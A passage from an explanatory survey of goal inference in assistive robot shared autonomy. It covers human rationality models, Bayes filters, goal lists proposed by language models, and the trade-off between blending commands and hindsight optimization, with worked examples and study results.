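Suppose one candidate has an error of 0.1 in each of three intervals and another has an error of 0.4 in each. With β = 1.2 and λ = 1, the total errors are 0.3 and 1.2, which favours the first candidate by about 3 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.175 and 0.7, and the odds fall to about 2 to 1. The robot only needs to measure the effect of the person's input on the system, not the input itself.

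The robot then chooses the next input that minimises the expected cost over all five candidates. This cost is the cost over the next interval plus an estimate of the cost-to-go after it. With a quadratic estimate and a simple approximation of the motion, the best input has a closed formula that depends on the candidates only through the average human input they predict. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues compared this method with using the stored robot policy for the most probable candidate and with averaging the stored robot policies by probability.

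All the results come from simulation. The first test was a standard nonlinear stabilisation problem. The study measured the error in the robot's estimate of the mix of levels with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Within eight seconds, the divergence fell from between 0.43 and 0.47 to 0.042 or less. The estimates were less accurate on a two-joint arm, with divergences between 0.16 and 0.48 after a minute. The costs on the stabilisation problem were as follows.

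| Robot's response | Accumulated cost | Robot's effort | Person's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the whole distribution | 112 | 26 | 68 |
| Policy for the most probable candidate | 188 | 182 | 65 |
| Average of the stored policies | 155 | 122 | 62 |

Responding to the whole distribution cut the cost by 40 and 28 percent compared with the two alternatives. Nearly all of the reduction came from the robot doing less, while the simulated person did 4 to 8 percent more. This could be worse for a user who finds every push tiring.

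Both experiments set λ to 1, so they did not test forgetting. In every interval, each simulated person picked one of the five policies in the robot's bank at random, and the robot knew the person's goal. The experiments therefore show that the robot can recognise behaviour it already has a model for. If someone reasoned in a different way, the robot would still assign the five levels probabilities that add up to 1, even if none of the levels fit.

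### Separating goals from biases

Laidlaw and Dragan assume that the walker only wants to get to the office. If there is a bakery on route A, the same walks may be the best way to get what the person wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions by itself. They call the rule that turns a person's goal into behaviour a planner, which includes all of the person's biases. Behaviour depends on the goal and the planner together, so different pairs can produce the same behaviour. If someone moves the arm left, both of these explanations fit:

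- The person wants the left bottle and always makes the cheapest move.
- The person wants the right bottle and always makes the most expensive move.

Watching the person in more situations does not solve the problem. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace a planner that maximises reward with one that minimises it, the behaviour stays the same in every situation. Any goal can fit any behaviour if we assume a planner that ignores the goal and just produces that behaviour.

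When several explanations fit the data, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so simplicity hardly favours either explanation. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible explanation is more complex than these because it also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears.

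They reply that the robot needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that cannot be derived from observation alone. Shared autonomy systems already make some. The two-bottle list excludes a person who wants nothing, and requiring β to be at least zero excludes a person who prefers worse moves. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the robot cannot test them from the person's behaviour alone, because it needs them to interpret that behaviour.

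Another approach is to learn the person's biases from calibration tasks with assigned goals, as designers do when fitting β, and then use those biases to infer unknown goals. In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues compared this with learning the rewards and the person's beliefs at the same time. Learning both together was better than chance but much worse than calibrating first. But calibration assumes that people will make the same kinds of mistakes in later tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, consider this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

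Shah and colleagues also explored whether a robot could learn the biases from data without a designer naming them. They represented the planner as a neural network based on value iteration. One version learned from some tasks with known rewards. The other had no known rewards, but its training kept the planner close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss outweighed the benefit. They concluded that robots need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in the known ones.

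### How errors in the model affect the inferred goal

No model of a person will be exact, so designers need to know how much a small error in the model can change the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a robot that chooses the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most likely. They proved that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in θ, but that this cannot happen on average if people's behaviour meets a certain condition.

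The first result applies when actions are continuous, as on a joystick. For any model and any set of recorded actions, we can construct a person who is as close to the model as we like but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its maximum. This person behaves as the model predicts except in ranges around the recorded actions. These ranges are so small that the overall difference is negligible, but they contain all the robot's data. Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in exactly these places.

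The second result limits the average error:

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) E[KL(person ‖ model)],

where θ* is the true value and θ̂ the inferred one. The right-hand side averages the KL divergence over the states that the person visits, so halving the divergence halves the limit. The condition is that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it must not become more attractive again as the reward grows further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. They warn that a designer who relies on the limit in such a case could get a badly wrong goal without noticing.

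The limit can also be too loose to guarantee much. For short-sighted people, the limit on the divergence is proportional to the error in the discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count. It is also divided by (1 − γ) twice, once using the person's γ and once using the model's, which multiplies it by about 10,000 when both are close to 0.99. The theory therefore supports improving the model but does not guarantee that a roughly correct model is good enough.

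To test the idea with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and tried to infer the position of the landing pad from how they played. They trained a policy to imitate the players' combined data, then inferred the position using models that ranged from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position. Combining the data hides differences between the players, so a single model may fit some of them poorly. Even a small error in position could lead a robot to choose the wrong bottle when two stand close together.

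Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found larger errors when they simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over random events. When the robot modelled these people with a softmax at β = 10, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its prior. This is consistent with the limit from Hong and colleagues, which allows large errors in the inferred goal when the model fits the person poorly. Modelling the right type of bias often helped a great deal, even when its strength was wrong. For short-sighted people, a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than the softmax.

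### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan and colleagues also found that a robot with a correct model can learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. In 20 small random decision problems, every bias they tried had this effect at some strength, except a distorted sense of gains and losses. Softmax noise can help too. A perfectly rational person always picks the better of two options, however small the difference, while someone who follows the softmax model picks the worse one more often when the difference is small. Over many choices, the robot can therefore also learn how much better one option is.

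Short-sightedness can also make it easier for a robot to infer what a person wants. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way, however much they valued speed, so their behaviour reduced the robot's uncertainty about what they wanted, measured as entropy, by only 0.3 percent. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot, which reduced the uncertainty by half.

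Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but have not tested this with real people. That may be reasonable when a demonstration serves only to teach. In shared autonomy, the same actions also move the robot's arm, so a person who acts short-sightedly to reveal the goal may also take longer to reach it.

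## Listing the possible goals and inferring the right one

A model of the person gives the probability of each action for a given goal. The robot needs the reverse, the probability of each goal given what the person has done, and it gets this from Bayes' rule. If b(g) is its belief in goal g before the person takes action u in state x, the belief afterwards is

b′(g) = P(u | x, g) b(g) / Σ P(u | x, g′) b(g′),

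where the sum runs over all the goals on the robot's list. The robot applies the rule after every action and uses each result as the starting belief for the next update. Engineers call this procedure a Bayes filter.

### From one push to a belief

In the example with the two bottles, suppose the robot initially considers both bottles equally likely and the person pushes left. At β = 1, this push has a probability of 0.57 if the person wants the left bottle and 0.08 if they want the right one. The robot's belief in the left bottle therefore rises to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.08) = 0.88. Other values of β give the following beliefs in the left bottle.

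| β | One push left | Two pushes left | One push forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.999994 | 0.50 |

If the costs stay the same from move to move, each push to the left multiplies the odds by exp(2β), each push to the right divides them by the same factor, and a forward push leaves them unchanged.

The table also shows the harm of overestimating β. A person with a true β of 0.5 who wants the left bottle pushes right by mistake 17 percent of the time, but a robot that assumes β = 3 predicts this only 0.2 percent of the time. After a single push to the right, the robot's belief in the right bottle is 0.998, when the correct belief is 0.73. If it starts helping at a probability of 0.8, as Fu and colleagues' robot does, it will act on that one push and be wrong about 27 percent of the time. With the correct β, it would wait for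 a second push.

### Why the robot must ignore its own movements

Bayes' rule needs the person's actions, but the arm's path is often easier to use. Some methods compare only the arm's starting position with its current one, and rate goals as more likely if this movement serves them efficiently. This works as long as only the person moves the arm. Javdani and colleagues point out that it creates positive feedback once the robot helps. The robot moves the arm towards the goal it already thinks most likely, treats that movement as evidence of what the person wants, and increases its estimate of that goal's probability.

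Suppose the person wants the left bottle but pushes the joystick right once by mistake. At β = 1, the robot's belief in the right bottle is now 0.88, so it moves the arm right. If it counts this movement as another push by the person, its belief rises to 0.98, and after one more such movement to 0.998, even though the person pushed the joystick only once.

Javdani and colleagues avoid the loop by using only the person's inputs as evidence:

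P(ξ | g) = Π π(u_t | x_t, g).

The robot's movements still affect the state x_t in which it judges each push, but they do not count as pushes. If the person lets go of the joystick, the arm may keep moving towards the position with the lowest expected cost, but the probabilities of the goals stay the same. The drawback is that if the person lets go because the robot is already doing the right thing, the robot learns nothing from this.

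Another solution, used by Jia and colleagues, is to predict the operator's mission only from what happened before the robot took over, when all the movement was the operator's own.

### Acting on an imperfect guess

Even with a reasonable β and clean evidence, the robot will often be wrong early on. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested whether these early guesses are still worth acting on. In their online game, a person and a simulated robot had to complete five or six tasks at different places on a map as quickly as possible. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, but others needed both at once.

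Each of the 196 participants played with three robots. The fixed robot kept to its first plan unless that plan became impossible. The reactive robot replanned when the person reached a task, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half of the participants, the predictive robot knew at once which task the person had chosen. For the other half, it used a softmax model and Bayes' rule to infer the task from the person's path.

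The inferring robot's belief was wrong about 27 percent of the time, and up to 41 percent on some maps. Even so, teams with this robot finished an average of 0.47 seconds sooner than teams with the reactive robot, while teams with the robot that knew the choice finished 0.69 seconds sooner. Participants also rated the inferring robot 0.9 points higher than the reactive one on a seven-point scale. The inferring robot kept replanning, so it could correct early mistakes.

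However, the error rate is weak evidence about real steering. Participants only clicked on a task, and the program then moved their figure along a curve that the experimenters had chosen to make inference difficult. The robot also had a complete list of goals, because participants could only choose tasks on the map.

### Objects, grasps and preferences

For a robot arm, the simplest list has one goal for each object in reach. But a person can pick up the same object in many ways. Javdani and colleagues give the example of a ball with 16 possible grasps. If the designer listed every grasp as a separate goal with the same starting probability, an object with three grasps would start out three times as likely as an object with one.

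Javdani and colleagues therefore keep the object as the goal and treat each grasp κ as a way of reaching it. To decide how to help, the robot uses the cheapest grasp, V_g(x) = min V_κ(x). To interpret a push, it combines all the grasps with the soft minimum. With β absorbed into the costs, this is the same as averaging the probability of the push over the grasps:

P(u | x, g) = Σ w_κ(x) P(u | x, κ), with w_κ(x) ∝ exp(−Ṽ_κ(x)).

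The grasps that are easiest to reach from the current position get the most weight. Sixteen identical grasps give the same result as one, so a long list of grasps does not give an object an advantage. The weights also change as the arm moves, which lets the person switch to another grasp without switching goals.

A robot can also build its list of possible goals from camera images. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) uses a depth camera on the gripper to find either whole objects or regions that the gripper could grasp. It discards anything more than a metre away or within one to three centimetres of the table surface, where labels and bumps can look like objects. It then updates the probability of each candidate as the gripper moves.

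Kenny and colleagues replayed recordings of 20 manipulation steps, such as parts of making tea, to this system. In every step, its estimate fell within the correct set of grasp candidates. The system reached a confident prediction after 3.7 seconds on average, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp anything. But all the recordings came from one operator, who drove the arm under cautious speed limits and held it still for ten seconds before each step. The robot gave no help during the recordings, so the operator alone controlled the gripper's movement. If a later version assists, as Kenny and colleagues plan, it will have to separate the operator's input from the robot's to avoid the feedback loop.

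Some goals are a matter of degree, such as how close to the table a robot should carry a cup. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes such preferences with continuous parameters θ of a cost function. Bayes' rule works as before, with an integral over θ in place of the sum. The robot can then represent preferences between any two the designer might have listed. But it can only learn about aspects of the task that the cost function includes. If the function has no term for the distance to the table, no value of θ explains why the person keeps pushing the arm down.

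### Goals that nobody listed in advance

In a kitchen, the possible goals include opening the oven, wiping a plate and putting the sponge in the microwave. No designer can list them all, and the robot would take too long to consider thousands of them after every push. One solution is to propose a few plausible goals, check them against what the person does, and keep proposing new ones.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea as a model of how people guess each other's goals. In its game, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and an observer guesses the word from between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks. The model proposes likely completions of the letters stacked so far and uses a softmax planner to evaluate how well each word explains all the moves. If the player puts "i" on "nk", the model might propose "pink".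 If the player then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to undo that move to spell it.

Each new word g gets the weight P(g, moves) / Q(g), where Q(g) is the probability of proposing it. Dividing by Q(g) prevents a word from gaining weight just because it is proposed often. This method is a particle filter, which approximates the full belief with a small set of weighted guesses, or particles. The model's guesses overlapped with those of 100 participants slightly more than exact inference over all the words did (0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1). The model was about as accurate as exact inference but needed much less computation. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as still favoring "atom" and "custom" after misleading early moves.

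Fu and colleagues use a particle filter to control a robot arm and a language model to propose the goals. The language model receives a text description of the scene and a list of the goals the person has already completed or rejected. It returns goals that pair an action with an object, such as Open(Oven). The system queries the model many times in parallel and groups the answers that mean the same thing.

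To decide when it has enough proposals, the system estimates the probability that the next one would repeat a goal it already has. The estimate, named after Good and Turing, is

coverage = 1 − f₁/n,

where n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. The system stops when coverage reaches 0.95, for example after 40 proposals with two goals that came up once. It drops these two and gives each remaining goal a starting weight equal to its share of the other 38 proposals. High coverage only means that the language model has started to repeat itself. It does not mean that the person's goal is on the list, and an unusual goal is the most likely to be missing.

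The robot then compares the joystick input with the movement it would make for each goal:

w′(g) ∝ exp(β (sim(u, a_g) + 1)) w(g).

Here a_g is the robot's own movement for goal g, and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. For two goals in opposite directions, a push straight towards one of them multiplies its odds by exp(2β), as in the bottle example. The robot does not always move in a straight line to the object. To open the oven, for instance, it first lines the gripper up with the door and then pulls.

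Fu and colleagues add two safeguards. The first caps each goal's weight at 0.95. Without the cap, five pushes to the left at β = 1 would give odds of 22,000 to 1 for the left bottle, and it would take five pushes to the right to bring them back to even. With the cap, two pushes to the right give the right bottle a probability of 0.74. The second safeguard applies when the input points away from the robot's movement for every listed goal, so that all the cosines are negative. The robot then gives the person full control, and the language model takes the failure into account in its next proposals.

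Twelve people tested the system on tabletop tasks in three scenes. The robot started with a library of suitable movements for two of the scenes but had none for the third, so users had to steer through every task there the first time. The language model then wrote code for new movements based on what they had done, and by the third attempt users completed every task. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with direct teleoperation, but users spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this system to the three alternatives. The objects had markers on them, so the robot did not have to recognise the objects themselves, and the study did not test whether vision errors would make the list of possible goals wrong.

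### Weighing goals or voting on them

*Casper*, one of the three alternatives, also starts with a list of goals from a foundation model that reads images. The list leaves out impossible combinations, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty. A second model looks at recent images and gripper positions and picks one goal from the list, rather than keeping a weight for each. The system runs this selection several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough runs agree. The person accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key, and if they accept, the robot carries out the whole step alone.

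This approach can draw on common sense that distances alone do not provide. Someone who carries a jar of pasta past a laptop on the way to a pot probably doesn't want to pour the pasta on the laptop. *Casper* reports that, in a study of its own system, 13 people without disabilities completed 88.9 percent of tasks with the system, 76.4 percent by direct teleoperation, and 45 percent with a Bayes filter based on the distance to each object. In one test, a distance-based baseline chose to pour the pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to the box.

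The Bayes filter behind that result had no information about which goals made sense, so the result does not show that Bayes filters are unsuitable. Fu and colleagues' filter gets some from the language model, by giving more initial weight to goals that the model proposes more often. Voting can also fail, because several runs of the same model can make the same mistake. Still, removing the vote from *Casper* led to more false predictions, however much of the person's movement the system had observed.

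Fu and colleagues compared their system with *Casper*, giving both the same library of movements and the same language model. Their system identified the goal more accurately, and some users complained that *Casper* "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The shared language model was not the one used in the original *Casper* study, which may have affected *Casper*'s accuracy. A wrong guess also disrupts the person more in *Casper*, because they have to stop and reject it. Fu and colleagues' robot contributes only a tenth of the command, so the person can overrule it by steering.

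### When the true goal is missing

Bayes' rule divides by the total over the list, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if no goal on the list fits the person's actions well. Suppose a cup that is not on the robot's list is straight ahead, beyond the two bottles. The person pushes forward five times towards the cup and then slips to the left once. If the costs stay the same, the forward pushes favour neither bottle, and at β = 3 the slip gives the left bottle a probability of 0.998.

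The robot can allow for a missing goal by adding a third hypothesis, "none of these", under which all three moves are equally likely. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, the same six pushes give "none of these" a probability of 0.89 and the left bottle only 0.11. At β = 1, however, "none of these" reaches only 0.29, because the model already gives forward pushes a probability of about a third. A low β keeps slips from changing the robot's estimate too much, but it also makes a missing goal harder to detect.

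Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, get a similar effect by estimating β separately for each goal. Their basic estimate is

β̂_g = t k / (2 D_g),

where t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions in an action. D_g is the extra cost of what the person has done so far, compared with the best path to g. For ten pushes in three dimensions, an extra cost of 3 gives an estimate of 5, and an extra cost of 30 gives 0.5. If the estimates for all the goals are low, the robot concludes that its list is incomplete. The person has full control whenever the estimate for the most likely goal is 1 or less.

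Zurek and colleagues tested this with a perfect path to a goal that was not on the list. The belief in one of the wrong goals quickly rose to 1, so a robot that based its help on this belief would have taken all control from the person. The estimates of β stayed low for both listed goals, so a robot that used them instead would have left the person in charge.

In a study with 11 users and a simulated arm, the robot did about as well as a standard assistant when it knew the user's goal. When the goal was not one it knew, users made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the standard assistant, which pulled them towards a known goal. They did no better than with direct teleoperation, because the robot could only help by not interfering.

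To help with a goal that is not on its list, the robot has to learn it. After users had demonstrated each new task five times, the robot learned a cost function for the task and added it to the list. This reduced the effort of pouring from a cup, a skill that was new to the robot. For a simple new position, it reduced the number of key presses but not the error.

Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very unsteady user with a familiar goal can look like someone with a new one. Bobu and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which a robot with a flexible set of hypotheses may find one that fits the person's input fairly well and treat the remaining mismatch as noise. Only more input, of more varied kinds, can then show that no single hypothesis explains all of it. Fu and colleagues' check is lenient in the same way, because a push 80 degrees away from a goal's direction still has a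 positive cosine. A longer list of goals makes it more likely that at least one lies within 90 degrees of any given push.

### People who change their minds

A person may also switch from one listed goal to another for reasons of their own. The plain Bayes filter handles this badly because it gives old inputs as much weight as new ones. After ten pushes to the left, someone who now wants the right bottle has to push right ten times to return the robot's estimate to 50:50.

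The usual solution is to let some probability leak between goals before each update. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, assume that the person keeps their current goal with probability κ and otherwise switches to any of the m − 1 others with equal probability:

b⁻(g) = κ b(g) + (1 − κ) (1 − b(g)) / (m − 1).

Bayes' rule then updates b⁻ instead of b. With κ = 0.99 and β = 1, three pushes to the right give the bottle on the right a probability of at least 0.84, no matter how long the person pushed left beforehand.

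Huang and colleagues also use 0.99, but they update 30 times a second, which implies that the goal changes about every three seconds. This is reasonable for their task, in which a person's hand moves between four parts and a storage area while the robot presses the finished pairs together. Someone who wants to pick up a bottle will usually keep that goal for longer, so at the same update rate the value should be much closer to 1.

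Their robot tracks intentions at two levels. The lower level is where the person's hand is going, and the upper level is whether the person is working independently or wants to guide the robot by hand, for example to redo a failed connection. The evidence for each upper intention is the average of the evidence for the lower intentions that belong to it, weighted by how likely they were before the update. If the robot infers that the person wants to guide it, it moves towards their hand. It then uses a second pair of intentions to check whether the hand is still approaching. If the hand turns towards the parts, the robot goes back to its own work.

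Ten people tried four systems, six times each, with the following average results.

| System | Time (s) | Failed connections per trial | Force applied by the person (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works alongside, no guidance | 103 | 1.84 | not measured |
| Person guides the robot throughout | 64 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Tracking without the check | 171 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Tracking with the check | 167 | 0 | 1.0 |

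Tracking was much less strenuous than constant guidance but took more than twice as long. The check shortened trials in which the robot wrongly inferred that the person wanted to guide it, from an average of 202 seconds to 178. The study did not include a system that offered the same kinds of help but assumed a fixed goal, so the results do not show how much the robot gained by expecting the goal to change.

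Leaking probability makes the robot forget all old evidence at the same rate, although some of it may still matter. If a cook chops vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew, the vegetables are still useful. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that works out which earlier actions to keep. It tracks several subsets of the person's actions and compares them with a library of ways to prepare each meal. If no subset fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the person has changed their mind.

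The robot then looks for a combination of earlier actions that does fit a recipe together with the latest one. It first drops the actions that appear in the fewest recipes, because these are the least likely to serve the new goal. It keeps up to three such combinations and uses a classifier, trained on 300,000 example sequences, to estimate which recipe the person is making. It also chooses its own actions so that the person's next step will reveal more about their goal.

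The main test used simulated cooks and 30 recipes, with 870 possible switches between them. Some cooks kept the same goal, some changed it once, and some changed it once and also made a mistake in 10 percent of their steps. When the goal changed, the robot stopped making wrong guesses earlier than a Bayes filter that allows for changes, and the cooking took fewer extra steps. When the goal stayed the same, both methods settled on the right recipe at about the same point. The robot both remembered more and acted to reveal the cook's goal, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

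The only test with a physical robot involved one of the researchers, who switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the Bayes filter did not detect it until the last step. The tests included at most one change of goal, though real cooks may change their minds more than once. The method assumes that nobody repeats a step. It also needs a complete list of recipes and takes two to five seconds to choose each action.

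An action that fits none of the expected goals may mean that the person has changed their mind or that their goal is missing from the robot's list. Ghose and colleagues' robot treats it as a change of mind because it assumes that the list is complete. Zurek and colleagues' robot assumes that the person has kept the same goal, so it treats a series of such actions as a sign of a missing goal. Fu and colleagues' robot can respond to either case by withdrawing and prompting the language model for new goals, but it cannot help until the model generates the right one.

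## Choosing help before the goal is known

Once the robot has a belief over the possible goals, it still has to decide how to move. It can wait until a single goal is likely enough and then help as if that goal were certain, which Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-act. Alternatively, it can look for movements that are useful for several goals at once, so that it can start helping earlier.

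### Predicting a goal and blending commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, described predict-then-act teleoperation as a weighted average. The robot picks the most likely goal, works out the command a that it would give to reach that goal, and executes

w a + (1 − w) u,

where u is the person's command and the blending weight w lies between 0 and 1. Many earlier systems fit this formula. An arm that takes over close to an object jumps from w = 0 to w = 1, while an arm that gently pushes the user away from obstacles keeps w constant.

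Dragan and Srinivasa argue that w should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. Confidence can be the probability of the predicted goal, or it can depend on distance, as in max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. The designer decides how quickly w rises. A timid robot never takes full control, however confident it is, while an aggressive one takes over once its confidence passes a threshold.

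Eight students tried both styles. They steered a robot arm towards one of two objects by moving their own arms in front of a sensor. In half of the tasks, the experimenters told the robot which object the student wanted. In the other half, the robot assumed the student wanted the nearer object, so its prediction was wrong until the student had almost reached the other one. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds. The aggressive style was 19 seconds slower overall, mainly because it did badly after wrong predictions, but it was faster for every student when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach.

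From these results, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) estimated in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the aggressive style saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. That figure is too precise for a study of eight people, but it shows how accurate a robot may have to be before it should take over. When the object was easy to reach and the prediction was right, some students still chose the slightly slower timid style because they felt more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the weight should depend on the individual user as well as on the robot's confidence.

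They also proved that blending cannot trap the person unless the robot responds to every input by pushing in exactly the opposite direction, with just enough weight to cancel it. Otherwise, some input will always move the arm, though the proof does not guarantee that it moves somewhere safe.

### Two safe commands can make a collision

Suppose a vase stands between the arm and a bottle, and the arm must pass at least 10 centimetres to either side of the vase's centre. The person steers 20 centimetres to the left of the centre, and the robot plans to pass 20 centimetres to the right. Both paths are safe, but blending them can cause a collision. If the robot's plan has weight w = 0.5, the arm goes straight into the vase. At w = 0.7 it passes 8 centimetres to the right of the centre, which is still too close. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision. Below 0.25 the robot barely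 helps, and above 0.75 it overrides someone who was steering safely.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, raised this objection to blending. The trouble is that the robot reduces its plans to a single best path before it considers which way the person wants to go. Trautman's alternative keeps all the safe paths and multiplies the robot's rating of each path f by a factor for how well it agrees with the person's path h:

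exp(−(h − f)² / 2γ).

The larger γ is, the less a path's score drops for differing from the person's path. Suppose the robot rates the right-hand path 0.6 and the left-hand path 0.4, and γ is 400 square centimetres. The right-hand path is 40 centimetres from the person's, so its score falls to 0.6 × exp(−2), or 0.08. The left-hand path matches the person's, so its score stays at 0.4 and the robot goes left.

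Trautman showed that this method reduces to ordinary blending when the robot's possible paths and the person's each form a single bell-shaped cluster. With several clusters, as around the vase, blending is generally not the best choice. Blending is most dangerous in cluttered places, since on an open table the midpoint between two safe paths is usually safe too. Trautman also objected that blending can use the same input twice, once to predict the goal and again in the average. Trautman made these arguments mathematically and ran no experiments. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, reports that others have since applied the method to wheelchairs.

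### Averaging costs over the possible goals

The robot can calculate the cost of each possible action under every goal and average those costs, instead of averaging two commands. Javdani and colleagues do this with hindsight optimization.

Write V_g^π(x) for the expected cost-to-go from state x if the person wants g and the robot follows policy π. For a belief b, the lowest cost the robot can achieve is

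V(b) = min_π Σ b(g) V_g^π(x).

The minimum is outside the sum because the robot has to choose one policy without knowing the goal. That policy can respond to what the person does later, so finding it means planning for every belief the robot might come to hold. With continuous movements, this is far too much computation. Hindsight optimization exchanges the minimum and the sum:

V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) min_π V_g^π(x) = Σ b(g) V_g(x).

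Now each goal has its own best policy, and V_g(x) is the ordinary cost-to-go when the robot knows the goal. The robot observes the person's command u and picks the action a with the lowest value of

Q_HS(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a).

This is the right score if the goal is hidden now but will be revealed immediately after the action.

V_HS is never higher than the true cost V. Under each goal g, any policy has a cost of at least V_g(x), the lowest possible cost for that goal. Averaging over the goals preserves this inequality for every policy, including the best one. Hindsight optimization can therefore underestimate the future cost, because it leaves out the cost of not knowing the goal.

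To calculate Q_g, the robot also needs to predict what the person will do next. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the person will stop steering and the robot will finish the task alone. Errors in the model of the person then affect only the robot's belief about the goal.

### The choice between the two bottles

Let p be the probability the robot assigns to the person wanting the left bottle. Moving left costs 2 extra if the person wants the right bottle, so its expected extra cost is 2(1 − p). The expected extra cost is 2p for moving right and always 0.5 for moving forward. The table compares hindsight optimization with a blender that waits until one bottle's probability reaches 0.8, the threshold in Fu and colleagues' system.

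| Belief in the left bottle | Left | Forward | Right | Hindsight optimization | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | forward | no help |
| 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.46 | forward | no help |
| 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.56 | left | no help |
| 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.76 | left | helps left |

The robot turns left once 2(1 − p) falls below 0.5, which happens when p passes 0.75. This threshold follows from the costs, so the designer does not choose it. If a wrong turn cost 5 instead of 2, the robot would keep going forward until p passed 0.9.

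How much earlier the help starts depends on what the person does. At β = 1, a single push to the left raises the belief to 0.88, and both systems help the person towards the left bottle. But if the person keeps pushing forward, the belief stays at 0.5. The blender then never helps, while hindsight optimization helps at every step.

A real arm can move in any direction, so Javdani and colleagues' robot cannot score every action. Instead, it follows the slope of the expected cost. Far from any object, its motion is the sum of a movement towards each goal, weighted by that goal's probability. If the bottles are 45 degrees to the left and right and equally likely, the sideways parts cancel and the robot moves forward with 71 percent of the strength it would use for a single known goal.

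In this simple setting, averaging costs gives nearly the same result as averaging commands. The cost in Javdani and colleagues' experiments also ignores obstacles, so it would not steer their robot away from the vase. If the cost included collisions, a path through the vase would score badly under every goal, and a robot that compared whole paths would reject it. A robot that only followed the slope might not find the way around.

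### Why the robot never tries to find out

Hindsight optimization places no value on information because it assumes that the goal is about to become known. Suppose the robot can either ask which bottle the person wants, at a cost of 0.6, or move forward, at a cost of 0.5. It moves forward. If the person gives no further sign and the costs stay the same, the robot faces the same choice at the next step and incurs a cost of at least another 0.5. The total is then at least 1.0, which is more than the cost of asking, but the robot chose to move because the formula counted only the first 0.5.

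Javdani and colleagues consider it acceptable for the robot not to gather information deliberately when the person uses a joystick, because the person's continued pushing already provides information. If the same movement suits all the goals, the robot does not need to tell them apart. If the goals require different movements, the robot can soon infer the right one from the person's pushes. To gather information deliberately, it would have to move the arm to where the person's next push would reveal the most about the goal, and earlier studies suggest that people dislike being used as a source of answers. The argument is weaker for someone who can give only a few commands a minute. Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot suits such cases better because it weighs the value of a question against the interruption.

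### Grasping and feeding

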